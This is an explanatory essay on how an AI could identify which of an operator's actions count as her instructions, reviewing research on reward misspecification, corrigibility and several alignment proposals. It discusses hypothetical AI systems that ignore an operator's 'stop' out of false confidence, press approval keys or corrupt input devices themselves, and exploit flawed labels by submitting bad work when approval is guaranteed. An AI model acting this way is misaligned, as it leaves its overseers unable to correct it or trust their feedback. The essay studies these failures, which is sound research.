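Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied errors of this kind. They imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper one next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In their model, a person with goals θ picks an option c from a set C with probability

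P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r is the reward that these goals give to an option, β is how reliably she picks the better options, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. The denominator contains everything she turned down. If the robot has the wrong set, it will give her credit for rejecting things she never considered.

A mistake about which options were available can reverse the AI's conclusion. Suppose an operator wants short reports, but her form offers only 8 pages or 10, so she chooses 8. The AI thinks the form offered 2, 4 or 8. It considers two hypotheses, that she likes short reports (each extra page changes βr by −½) or that she likes long ones (each extra page changes βr by +½). Her choice favours the first by 2.7 to one under the correct list, but under the AI's list it favours the second by 24 to one, because she appears to have picked the longest report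 available.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes according to whether the truly best option was available to the person and how the robot's list related to hers. They tested each class 24 times in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and might cross lava. The robot saw one demonstration, inferred what the simulated person wanted, and planned its own route. Regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one.

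| Class | Best option is on | Robot's list, compared with the person's | Typical effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both lists | Leaves out some of her options | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both lists | Adds options she lacks | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both lists | Does both | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | The robot's only | Adds options she lacks | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | The robot's only | Does both | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

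The report example belongs to class B3, the only one in which a person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. The average regret in this class comes from a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually made no difference to what the robot did. Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one.

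Two of the five classes tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been, so false assumptions don't always produce overconfidence. But the robot saw only one demonstration in these tests, whereas Berk's result applies after a great many observations.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of options when in doubt. In the report example, adding the 10-page option to the AI's list reduces the odds from 24 to one to about 7 to one, which is better but still wrong. They also point out that a robot can easily detect its error if a person does something that isn't on its list, and that it should then fall back on a safe policy. This check doesn't work for the keyboard hypothesis, because the operator could have typed any string that a cat can type.

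### Whether small errors stay small

All this might not matter if slightly wrong assumptions led only to slightly wrong conclusions. Researchers have reached different views about this.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that an AI can get a person's goals badly wrong even when its model of her is arbitrarily close to correct. They can construct such a person for any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, but they consider her unlikely, because her behaviour has to differ from the model at exactly the actions that happened to be recorded.

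Their main result is more hopeful. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't switch her to vanilla. Under a precise version of this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the AI's model of it,

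where c is a positive constant that depends on the person and the model. Halving the divergence then halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The AI had to infer the pad's position from how they played. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that assumed near-perfect piloting made large errors, but the errors shrank as its model of the players became more accurate.

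Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Most models of behaviour include a discount rate, which determines how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the rate the AI assumes, however small, can make the preferences it infers almost unrelated to the real ones.

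For example, suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for the operator, but the AI assumes 0.91. The operator is indifferent to visiting a certain room for one step. The AI could explain this by supposing that she gains 910 on entering and loses 1,000 on leaving, which cancel at its rate because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. At her real rate, these rewards would make each visit worth 910 − 900 = 10. If her real preferences are worth about 1 each, this imaginary one will outweigh them, and larger imaginary rewards would increase the error.

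Skalse and Abate proved similar results for small errors about how the world works and small changes in the observed behaviour. In the standard models, a wrong estimate of how randomly the person chooses is harmless. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because they use the distance between the numbers that describe two sets of goals. If the numbers are tiny, a goal and its exact opposite will be close together.

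The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that standard methods can't rule out large errors, but they don't show that such errors are common. They also note that restricting the possible goals might avoid some of their results. Hong and colleagues mostly study what usually happens, and they find small errors in small tasks. In Lunar Lander, the AI had to infer only one number, so it had few ways to go wrong.

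Both papers also assume that the recorded actions are the person's. A cat occasionally walking on the keyboard changes the observed behaviour only slightly, but Skalse and Abate find no guarantee against small changes of this sort. The bound from Hong and colleagues may not offer much protection either, because a model that gives "gggghbn" almost no chance of appearing can have a large divergence from the data even if the cat is rarely on the keyboard.

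### How false confidence ends deference

An assistance game is supposed to give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, explains the reason with the off-switch game, in which a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose an agent has drafted an email for its operator. Sending it is worth 10 to her if she wants it sent and −10 if she doesn't, and the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she does. Sending it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks and she always answers correctly, it gets 10 when she wants the email sent and 0 otherwise. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, more than either alternative, so the agent asks.

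The gain from asking is 4 here, but it shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If p is the probability that she wants the email sent, the gain is 10(1 − p). At odds of a billion to one, the gain is about a hundred-millionth of a point. Asking takes up her time and the agent's, so in practice the agent would send the email without asking.

Suppose she sees this and says "stop", and that she gives the wrong instruction 10 per cent of the time. An agent that was 60 per cent sure will now think there is about an 86 per cent chance that the email is a mistake, and it will stop. An agent that was 99.9 per cent sure will still be 99.1 per cent sure, so it will decide that she has probably made an error and send the email. With this error rate, any agent that starts out more than 90 per cent sure will ignore her.

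If the agent's confidence were justified, ignoring her would usually be what she wanted. But an agent that has settled on the keyboard as her output channel will have counted everything typed on it as her opinion, including what her son and the cat typed. She may also have shouted "stop" instead of typing it, and such an agent wouldn't count a shout as her action.

A commenter on the post argued that a person's mistakes do little harm if the machine knows exactly what kind of mistakes she makes. In the commenter's view, the harm comes from a wrong model of her or wrong starting beliefs about what she might value. The respondent agreed that this is a severe problem, doubted that anyone could reduce these errors to zero, and favoured systems that tolerate them, perhaps by remaining uncertain between several models of the person or by not using Bayesian inference. Wentworth's objection applies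 again to uncertainty between models if all of the models are false.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, likewise report that machines in assistance games may ignore instructions if their starting beliefs are inaccurate or the person is not very rational. They add that nobody had yet found an algorithm that makes a system accept correction in every plausible toy example.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes other failures as less worrying. For example, a machine that expects many more rounds may wait for more information when told to switch off. This is disobedient but does no immediate harm, whereas a machine with false confidence goes ahead with what the person tried to stop.

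### Settling for something rough

A rough channel may be good enough. People use word processors even though a cat can walk across the keyboard, and hikers manage with maps on which the mountain has no exact edge. The evidence supports this for modest tasks. The median regret in the tests by Freedman and colleagues was zero, and the errors in Lunar Lander shrank as the model improved.

A rough channel works when mistakes do little harm and the operator can see and undo them. It works less well when an AI draws general conclusions from the signals and acts on those conclusions in new situations. Hong and colleagues warn that somebody might rely on their bound when its assumptions don't hold and get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it. Wentworth could accept this, since he grants that some devices are better than others.

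Another option is to use several devices at once, and Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data. The AI should treat each device as partial evidence. If it treats them as rival candidates for the output channel, it will end up ignoring all but one. Suppose that a keyboard, a microphone and a camera each mislead the AI 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Two or more will be wrong at once about 0.7 per cent of the time, so a majority vote is much safer than any single device.

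The improvement depends on the devices making errors independently. If something misleads all three at once 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, and better devices can't bring this below 1 per cent. An AI that controls the computer connected to all three devices could corrupt them all at once at any time.

The AI could also guard against the worst candidate. Suppose sending an email is worth 10 if the keyboard carries the operator's wishes and −50 if her voice does, and waiting is worth 0 either way. An AI that maximises expected value will send the email if it is a billion to one in favour of the keyboard. One that picks the action with the best worst case will wait however much evidence favours the keyboard. Supervaluationists might approve, since this AI acts only when acting is better than waiting under every candidate.

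This is the most useful of the three approaches when an action is dangerous and waiting does little harm. But it can't help if all the candidates are wrong in the same way, for instance if the operator is shouting from a corridor where no device can pick up her voice. It also depends on who draws up the list. If the list includes implausible candidates, such as the cat's preferences or every creak of the floorboards, almost any action will conflict with one of them, and the AI will do nothing. Doing nothing must also be safe. Carey and Everitt make this a separate condition, called caution, in their definition of a controllable system. It requires that the person can shut the system down at any point without expecting to end up worse off than some neutral level.

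### From places to functions of the world

The best reply to Wentworth is that the AI could consider different hypotheses. It could believe that 97 per cent of keypresses are the operator's, rather than all of them, and this might be true. More generally, its hypotheses could be functions that take a complete history of the world and return a list of her actions. One such function would return a list that includes her keypress at nine and her shout at eleven but not the cat's typing at noon. If some cases are vague, there may be many equally good functions, but they will all give the same results in the clear cases.

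This defeats the reconstructed argument as it stands, because the argument's premise that every hypothesis is false was about places. Berk's result then helps the AI, provided the AI's data can distinguish the right function from the others.

Observations often can't show an AI which output channel is the right one. A function that returns the keys pressed by the operator gives the same output as one that returns the keys pressed by whoever is sitting in her chair, until somebody else sits there. To learn that 97 per cent of the keypresses are hers, the AI needs some cases in which it already knows who pressed the key.

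The AI has to work out her goals at the same time, and an error about her goals can cancel out an error about the channel. Suppose she approves nine invoices out of ten. Perhaps she wants them paid and all her clicks are actions. Or perhaps she wants them unpaid, clicks "approve" out of habit, and acts only when she refuses one. Both explanations predict the record equally well if the second describes her habit in enough detail. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this in general. As Skalse and Abate report, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner biased towards overall simplicity can't infer both a person's goals and how she acts on them from a single set of data.

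The function must also pick the right scale. The discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of making paperclips, which could count as one action, part of running a factory, or a series of bends in a wire. The reply there calls choosing between these levels an unsolved problem for reward learning in general.

Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis helps less than one might hope, because it also has to give a probability to each observation. Since it could mean almost anything, it has to spread its probability thinly. If it gives the observations an average probability of 0.5, the keyboard hypothesis will be ahead by about 750 to one after ten seconds.

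With a wider set of hypotheses, the AI can therefore be right, but predicting the record well doesn't guarantee that it is. The AI also needs something that connects a function with the operator, such as examples of her actions that people have labelled, or a definition of action that doesn't mention a device.

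## Ways to define a human's action without naming a device

One way to define an action without mentioning a device is to ask how it would change if its consequences changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Philosophers apply a similar condition to the nervous climber, but Kenton and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure that an experimenter could follow.

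### A mouse on ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

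If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3, so a mouse that knows its surroundings goes right.

Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variables. Object-level variables record what happens in a single run: which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which records how it comes about. The mechanism is the 0.75 for the mouse's position, the 0.9 for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule, such as "go right", for the choice.

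An experimenter who picks up the mouse once and puts it on the left changes an object-level variable. To change a mechanism, she could put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten in every run. Once the mouse had learned this, it would switch to the left, because choosing right would succeed only 30 per cent of the time. It would also switch if, instead, the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. The ice, by contrast, stays equally slippery wherever the cheese is.

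Two more checks identify which variable is the decision and which is the goal. If the mouse's choice stopped affecting where it went, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the cheese, so the choice must be a decision made for its effects. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer adapt to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the agent each belongs to.

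### Swapping two keys

Suppose an AI drafts emails, and for each one its operator presses Y to send it or N to cancel it. She wants to send 80 per cent of them. An experimenter swaps the two keys, so that Y cancels and N sends, and tells her about the swap. Her share of Y presses falls from 80 to 20 per cent. The cat still steps on the two keys equally often.

This test can distinguish a person from a cat where a cat detector such as PawSense fails. When the operator slaps the keyboard to stop an email, PawSense might block her because she presses the keys as a cat does. But she would stop slapping if she learned that a slap would send every email at once, while the cat would still lie down on the keys.

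She has to know about the change. If nobody tells her that the keys have been swapped, she will keep pressing Y and look as unresponsive as the cat. If Y released a treat, the cat might learn to press it, and its presses would then count as decisions too. That would be correct, since a cat is an agent, but it would not help a machine learn what the operator thinks of its emails.

A harder problem is that the test applies to a variable over many runs and not to a single keypress. Suppose the cat makes one press in ten. When the experimenter swaps the keys, the share of all presses that are Y falls from

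0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

to 0.23. The variable "which key went down" has clearly adapted, so the test classifies it as a decision, including the tenth of its values that came from the cat. The designer could avoid this by using one variable for the operator's presses and another for the cat's, but only if she already knew who had pressed the key each time.

An AI that controls the keys would also pass the test. If it wants the emails sent, it will press Y before the swap and N afterwards. The test therefore shows that an agent is controlling the keys, but not whether that agent is the human or the AI.

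This is especially awkward for assistance games, in which the machine has the same goal as the person. Kenton and colleagues tried their procedure on one. It found the right causal connections but assigned both the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent, because it groups decisions by the goal they serve and here there was only one goal. Kenton and colleagues knew that this case broke one of their assumptions, and they hope that later work will separate agents who share a goal. The procedure would identify an AI with a different goal as a second agent, provided the model had separate variables for the AI's decisions and the human's, so it works better on such an AI than on the helpful one the designer is trying to build.

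The test may be more useful for telling whether an AI interferes with a device on purpose. The experiments in REALab, a simulation that stores feedback in the positions of two blocks, come close to a causal test. Agents disturbed the blocks far more often when their reward depended on the blocks than when it didn't, which clumsiness alone would not explain.

Strictly, the training process adapted in that experiment, not the agents, because the experimenters trained a new agent for each condition. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for a thermostat. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

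### The variables come first

The causal test doesn't refer to a keyboard, but its answer depends on which variables someone chooses to include. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the real decision, the procedure will label the decision's effects as decisions instead.

In the earlier example of the operator who types "wait", the text is her decision if the model includes only the text that reaches the AI. If the model also includes her keystrokes, they become the decision and the text becomes a consequence, because autocorrect doesn't adapt its rules to her goals. Adding her finger movements or the activity in her motor cortex would move the decision further inward. The test therefore tends to select the innermost link in the model that responds to her goals, and it can't show that the model should have included more links.

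Kenton and colleagues also require a clear procedure for measuring each variable and for setting it. Both are easy for a key press. An experimenter could test a nod too, by telling the operator that the AI will now treat nodding as a no and seeing whether she stops. She would probably stop if her nods were deliberate, but might not if they were absent-minded. However, a camera would have to record her head, and a person or program would have to decide which movements counted as nods.

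In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth discusses the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by swimming onward while the concentration is rising and, when it is falling, stopping, tumbling and setting off in a random direction. Biologists say that the bacterium gathers information and makes decisions, but their models describe only its chemistry. Wentworth says that nobody knows how to start from such low-level dynamics and work out a system's goals or its model of the world. A causal test of the mouse begins with variables such as "position" and "cheese", so somebody has already done much of the work of getting from low-level dynamics to goals and world models.

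His other example concerns the proof's assumption that agents maximise expected utility. In a market whose traders together hold 150 shares each of Apple and Google, the traders might exchange the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which earlier trades led to those holdings and who became rich from them. No single set of preferences over shares describes the market, even if nobody can make easy money from it. The guarantee would not cover such a system, and it might not cover an operator whose preferences depend on how she reached her present situation.

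### A border around the body

A different approach draws a border around the person and counts whatever crosses it from the inside. The mathematical tool for this is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in the sense that

P(inside, outside | border) = P(inside | border) × P(outside | border).

Someone who already knows the state of a Markov blanket, the border between an inside and an outside, learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has used Markov blankets to define what he calls boundaries. He divides a boundary into a part that the inside mainly controls and a part that the outside mainly controls. The muscles of the operator's fingers and mouth would belong to the first part, and her eyes and ears to the second.

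If we know exactly what her fingers did, learning that she wanted the email sent won't help us predict which key went down. Her wishes affect the key only through her fingers, so her fingers belong to the border. If she used a brain-computer interface, electrodes in her motor cortex would carry information out of her body without any movement, so the border would have to include them.

Under this approach, the cat's typing is not the operator's, because it never passed through her muscles, and neither is anything an AI enters by software. A nod counts even if nobody listed nodding as an option. But a slip of the finger crosses the border in the same way as a deliberate keypress, and so do a hiccup, a blush and the warmth of her hands. A complete record of what crosses the border would therefore contain all her output in the broad sense, including her actions, without identifying which parts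 are actions.

A designer also has to choose the right border. A cat has a border like this, and so, approximately, do a keyboard, a brain and a house with a family in it. The equation doesn't identify which border belongs to the person whose wishes matter. It also rarely holds exactly, because real borders leak, so the designer must decide how much leakage to allow. And a machine with a keyboard and a camera never observes the whole border, so it still has to work out from those devices whose muscles moved, which was the original difficulty.

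### A table of choices

Cartesian frames, a theory by Scott Garrabrant, begin with neither a device nor a body. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it, a frame consists of a set A of acts the agent can choose, a set E of states of the environment, and a function A × E → W that gives the world resulting from each combination. It can be written as a table:

| | The cat stays away | The cat presses Y first |
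|---|---|---|
| She presses Y | Email sent | Email sent |
| She presses N | Email not sent | Email sent |

The theory uses controllables instead of outputs. An agent can ensure a property of the world if some row has that property in every column, and can prevent it if some row lacks it in every column. The agent controls the property if it can do both. The operator can ensure that the email goes out by pressing Y, but she can't prevent it, because the cat may press Y first. She therefore doesn't control whether the email goes out. If we assume that the cat stays away, only the left-hand column remains, and she does control it.

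*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The agent controls whether it carries one, in rain or sun. But if the frame also includes a column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, the agent controls nothing.

The theory also covers what a second device adds. Garrabrant and colleagues compare two frames for a driver. In the first, she can take the highway or a seaside road that is slow in the rain. In the second, she has also discovered a country road that is pleasant in any weather, so her table is larger but still contains all her old options. Similarly, if the operator gets a microphone and can shout "stop", which cancels the email whatever the cat has done, the table gains a row with "not sent" in both columns, and the operator now controls whether the email goes out.

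Controllables reduce the need to choose which step from brain to text counts as a person's output. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* discusses whether a speaker's output is the way she moves her mouth or the words she says, and treats both as facts she may be able to make true or false. Similarly, an operator may control her finger, the key and the text at once.

Whether two acts count as different depends on how finely the table describes the world. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every column. Typing "wait" and deleting it is therefore the same act as typing nothing if the worlds record only the text that reaches the AI, but a different act if they record every keystroke.

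One result about input devices is that an agent can't observe what it controls. In this theory, an agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. Suppose an AI can guarantee that "yes" appears in the reply box and can also guarantee that it doesn't. If the AI could observe whether "yes" appears, it would have the option of keeping "yes" out if it appears and putting it in if it doesn't. No outcome could satisfy that rule, so the AI can't have that option and therefore can't observe whether "yes" appears.

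This is a formal counterpart to the wireheading of an input device, because an AI with full control of the reply box can't also use the box as evidence. The result is limited, though, because a frame treats a whole history as the outcome of one choice. By the afternoon, an AI may no longer be able to change the reply that the operator gave in the morning, and its afternoon choices can then depend on that reply. The keypad that signs its messages would help because it takes control of the reply away from the AI.

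But a frame can't identify the operator. The theory assumes that an agent can freely choose from certain options, and the person who draws the table decides what they are. She could also swap the rows and columns, so that the cat's options become the rows and the operator becomes part of the cat's environment. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. In their example, a corporation can be one agent, or its sales department and a personal assistant can be agents within it. An operator and her AI could likewise be one agent or two.

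A frame also doesn't describe what anyone did. The outcome "Email sent" appears in three of the four cells of the table above, so an AI that finds that the email was sent can't tell from the table who pressed the key.

### A message that serves as a landmark

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is a method that looks for a single message instead of all of a person's actions. A computer generates a large random file, the question, and sends it to the user. She reads it, thinks for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI's program only waits until the answer arrives. The AI then pursues a goal that depends on what she would have answered if the question had been different. The different question might ask her to score the AI's possible actions.

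The AI needs a way to find the question inside a complete model of the universe, which describes physical states rather than files. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, call the file a blob and locate it with a pair of programs. One splits a state of the world into the blob and everything else, and the other puts the two parts back together. To ask a different question, the AI replaces the blob with another string of the same length and reassembles the state. It then looks for the answer in the futures that follow.

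Many pairs of programs might do this, so simpler and faster ones get more weight. A long random file helps penalize programs that contain the question instead of finding it in the world, because such a program has to be about as long as the question. If the file has a million random bits, that program needs about a million too, while one that specifies where to look on a particular disk might need only a few thousand. A cat also won't type the same million bits by accident.

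Something that wanted to influence the AI might copy the file on purpose. Leake and Persson therefore have the AI choose, from the states of the world that contain a match, the ones closest in time. Each answer also carries a signature that people can compute but the AI can't, for instance because the calculation requires a quantum computer and the AI has only an ordinary one. They give the requirements for such a signature but don't specify one, and they leave open how best to combine the scores from different hypotheses.

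QACI deals better than the other proposals with an AI that types its own instructions. The user writes the original answer before the AI starts making decisions, so the AI can't have written it. She also has a day to write it, which is long enough to correct most typing mistakes. And a team could guard one computer for a day much more easily than every device she uses for the rest of her life.

Still, the AI locates a file, not the person who wrote it. If the cat adds a line just before she sends the answer, that line is part of the answer. If she falls asleep and her son finishes it, his text counts as hers. The team can prevent this on the real day, but the AI's goal depends on days that never happened. If the question had been alarming, she might have gone home and left a colleague to reply, and the definition would then use what the colleague wrote.

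QACI doesn't capture a nod unless she puts what she meant by it into words. This restriction is deliberate, and reasonable for a person with a whole day to write. Her channel is narrow, but she uses it under good conditions. The drawback is that the AI has to predict how an actual person would spend a day thinking about a question that nobody asked her.

### A person as a running program

The most ambitious proposal identifies a person with a computation, wherever it runs. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel developed a theory for agents that reason about a universe they are part of. Each hypothesis covers both physical states and computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines roughly which computations the physical universe is running. An AI that reasoned this way could in principle recognise an adding program whether it ran on a chip or on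 an abacus.

Vanessa Kosoy's alignment proposal PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) builds on this theory. In each hypothesis, the AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from ever running. The operator is a precursor because she could have left the computer off. The programmers and the electrician who wired the building are precursors too. The cat may also be one, if it could have pulled out a cable at the right moment.

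A classifier must then separate the humans from everything else. Kosoy particularly wants to exclude hypotheses in which another agent simulates the AI's world to mislead it. Finally, the AI pursues the goals of the human precursors, or of the user alone.

Kosoy suggests finding the user by looking for the causally nearest precursor. To measure closeness, we can suppose that somebody acts at random for a while and check how soon and how clearly this shows up in what the AI observes, then do the same in the other direction. The operator reads what the AI writes and replies within seconds, but the electrician's work may take years to affect anything the AI observes. The cat's steps reach the AI as quickly as the operator's typing, but the cat seldom looks at the screen. Here the keyboard serves only as a link between two agents, to help show who is there, so it doesn't have to carry all of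 the operator's actions or exclude everyone else's.

The AI also has to work out the goal of the program it has found. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the program. If only one random policy in a million would do as well, the program is very good at pursuing that goal, which is evidence that it has that goal. The AI has to favor simple goals, because otherwise the best match would always be the goal of doing exactly what the program does. The method allows for human error, since an operator who sometimes hits the wrong key is still much better than chance at getting her emails sent.

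An AI would gain little under PreDCA by forging its operator's input. The AI's precursors are agents that existed independently of its choices, so it can't change who they were or what they wanted by typing "yes" in the reply box. It would also gain little by manipulating the operator into changing her mind, since it serves the goals she had before the manipulation.

Kosoy has acknowledged that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. So the theory might locate every agent in a room and still need someone to specify how to tell a human from a cat. She also concedes that once the AI is confident that it has identified its user, it will defer to the user only as far as the goals it has inferred require. If it has identified the wrong program, it could ignore its operator out of false confidence, as a machine in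 an assistance game can.

A program has definite inputs and outputs, so treating the operator as a program does in a sense give her an output channel, inside the mathematics. A further difficulty is that it isn't obvious which program she is. It could be her whole nervous system, the part of her brain that plans, or perhaps her brain together with the notebook in which she records her decisions. A slip of the finger might be the program's own error on one of these choices and an accident in its environment on another. Kosoy and Appel's theory is meant to settle which computations are running, but all of these might be running, so the theory may not identify which one is the operator.

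### Four cases

The proposals can be compared on four events: the cat steps on Y, an AI presses Y itself, the operator reaches for N and hits Y by mistake, or she nods without typing anything. Each proposal's result depends on something that somebody has to supply beforehand, listed in the last column of the table. The causal test needs a list of variables, which is fairly easy to write for a gridworld and hard for an office. PreDCA requires the least knowledge of the office, but it requires a theory of which computations are people.

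| Proposal | The cat | The AI at the keys | A slip of the finger | A nod | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal test | Doesn't adapt, but counts if it shares a variable with her presses | Adapts, and merges with her if it has the same goal | Counts if it shares a variable with her presses | Counts if it adapts and someone measures it | The variables, and ways to measure and set them |
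| Boundaries and Markov blankets | Excluded | Excluded | Counts | Counts | Which border is hers, and a way to observe it |
| Cartesian frames | Part of her environment | Part of her environment, or of a team with her | Limits what she controls | Counts if it is among her options | Her options, and that she chooses freely among them |
| QACI | Counts if its typing is in the answer | Can't have written the original answer | Counts unless she corrects it | Lost | That the answer is hers, and that the AI can predict her other answers |
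| PreDCA | Excluded if the classifier works | Can't make itself the user by typing | An imperfection, or an accident outside the program | Evidence about her goals if the AI can observe it | Which program she is, and a classifier for humans |

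## Whether understanding people removes the need for a channel

Each way of defining a human's action without naming a device requires someone to supply something first, such as a list of variables or a classifier for humans. People understand each other without either. If a new assistant finds "gggghbn" on his employer's screen and a cat on her desk, he won't take the text for an instruction, even though nobody has told him where her output channel is. Rohin Shah expects machines to learn the same common sense, and if he is right, they may not need a channel.

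### What Shah and Wentworth disagreed about

In the comments on *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Shah argued that developers will build systems with common sense because useful tasks require it, and that common sense already deals with most or all of the problems in the post. An AI would still have to apply its common sense when interpreting instructions, which Shah thought would probably happen automatically if people gave the instructions in ordinary language, as they do with human assistants. It would also have to be honest with people, which he considered mostly a separate problem.

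Wentworth replied that people can solve these problems without knowing how to make a machine solve them. He doubted that machine learning would find the right kind of common sense without a theoretical breakthrough. Shah gave two reasons for thinking it would. Toddlers often take things too literally and later learn not to, so a learning algorithm could presumably do the same. Common sense also helps with prediction. If somebody complains of getting a million packets of hot sauce, a system that has learned how people exaggerate will better predict how many are in the bag.

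Wentworth then distinguished the common sense that helps with almost any goal, which he expected an AI to learn, from the common sense needed to serve a particular person, which he did not. If an AI's objective refers to whatever the keyboard records, random letters count as much as the operator's words. Even if the AI understands that the letters didn't come from a human, it has no reason to act on that understanding.

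Shah agreed that a system built to maximise the numbers entered on a keyboard would have common sense but not use it to interpret the numbers. He hoped that developers would instead train AI systems to follow instructions, with people scoring how much they approved of each response. Many policies would fit those scores, but he thought the most natural one might be to predict what a real person would think of each possible action and choose the one she would like best.

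Wentworth objected that everything now depended on what "natural" meant. If it meant best at predicting the scores, the winning policy would simulate a person at a keyboard in detail and predict what she would type rather than what she wanted. Any problem that a person can't solve by typing at a keyboard would remain unsolved.

Shah accepted that the most accurate policy would have this fault. He didn't expect training to produce it, because simulating the whole room is much more complex than working out what somebody wants. He called this an empirical prediction and said that nobody could know in advance whether his approach would work. He also didn't claim that it would work for arbitrarily capable systems. Wentworth said he agreed with all of that, so the main question left between them is which policies training actually produces.

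### Labels that a cat helped to write

Wentworth's objection applies to any machine that learns from labels. A physical process produces the labels, so the machine can learn either what the labels are about or how the process works. Where these would lead to different predictions, a machine that has learned how the process works predicts the labels better.

Suppose an operator judges 1,000 draft emails by pressing Y or N. Her cat lies on Y every day at noon, approving ten drafts she would have rejected. A machine could learn her standards and treat those ten labels as noise, or it could also learn the rule that everything passes at noon. The first model predicts 990 labels correctly and the second predicts all 1,000, so training on accuracy favours the second. A machine that used the second model to get approvals would submit its worst drafts at noon.

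Shah's point about complexity can be made precise by counting bits, the units in which information theory measures the length of a description. A model that expects 1 per cent of labels to differ from her wishes needs about

1,000 × [0.01 log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 log₂(1/0.99)] ≈ 81 bits

to record which ones do. The second model avoids this cost but has to describe the cat's effect. It gives a shorter description overall if it can do that in fewer than 81 bits, or about ten typed characters. A rule like "12h: yes" would just fit. A habit that took a paragraph to explain would not, and the simpler model would win. With a million labels and the same share of errors, the limit would rise to about 81,000 bits, enough for several pages about the cat.

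This supports Shah's view when data are limited and Wentworth's when they are plentiful. It also weakens the comparison between a person's wishes and a simulation of the whole room, because a learner can start with the person's wishes and add short rules about how her labels go wrong. These rules are worthwhile only if the errors are predictable, so a rule about the cat would hardly help if it stepped on the keys at random.

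Neural networks don't learn by minimising description length in this exact sense. Language models are also trained on enormous amounts of text before anyone scores their answers. Much of that text is about what people want, so a model may already represent a person's wishes fairly accurately when the scoring begins. That is a reason to favour Shah's prediction, although a model could also learn from the same text how tired people fill in forms.

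### Wanting things that nobody observes

Even perfect labels might not be enough. In a later post, *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth assumes that a person has a full Cartesian boundary, so her actions are unambiguous. He argues that an AI would still have trouble learning her values, because they concern things in her own picture of the world that she often can't observe.

In his model, she chooses the action a that maximises

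E[u(X) | a],

where X contains the variables in her picture of the world and u measures how much she values each combination. Many of these variables are latent, which means that she infers them instead of observing them. One might be whether a stranger is happy. Her choices depend on her estimate of the stranger's happiness, but she cares about the happiness itself.

Suppose an AI shows a woman pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country she seldom hears about. If the pictures don't show it, she may rank this world as highly as a peaceful one. If they include news reports of mass graves, she will rank it low, and the AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. In both cases she ranks the worlds sincerely, and the AI records her ranking correctly.

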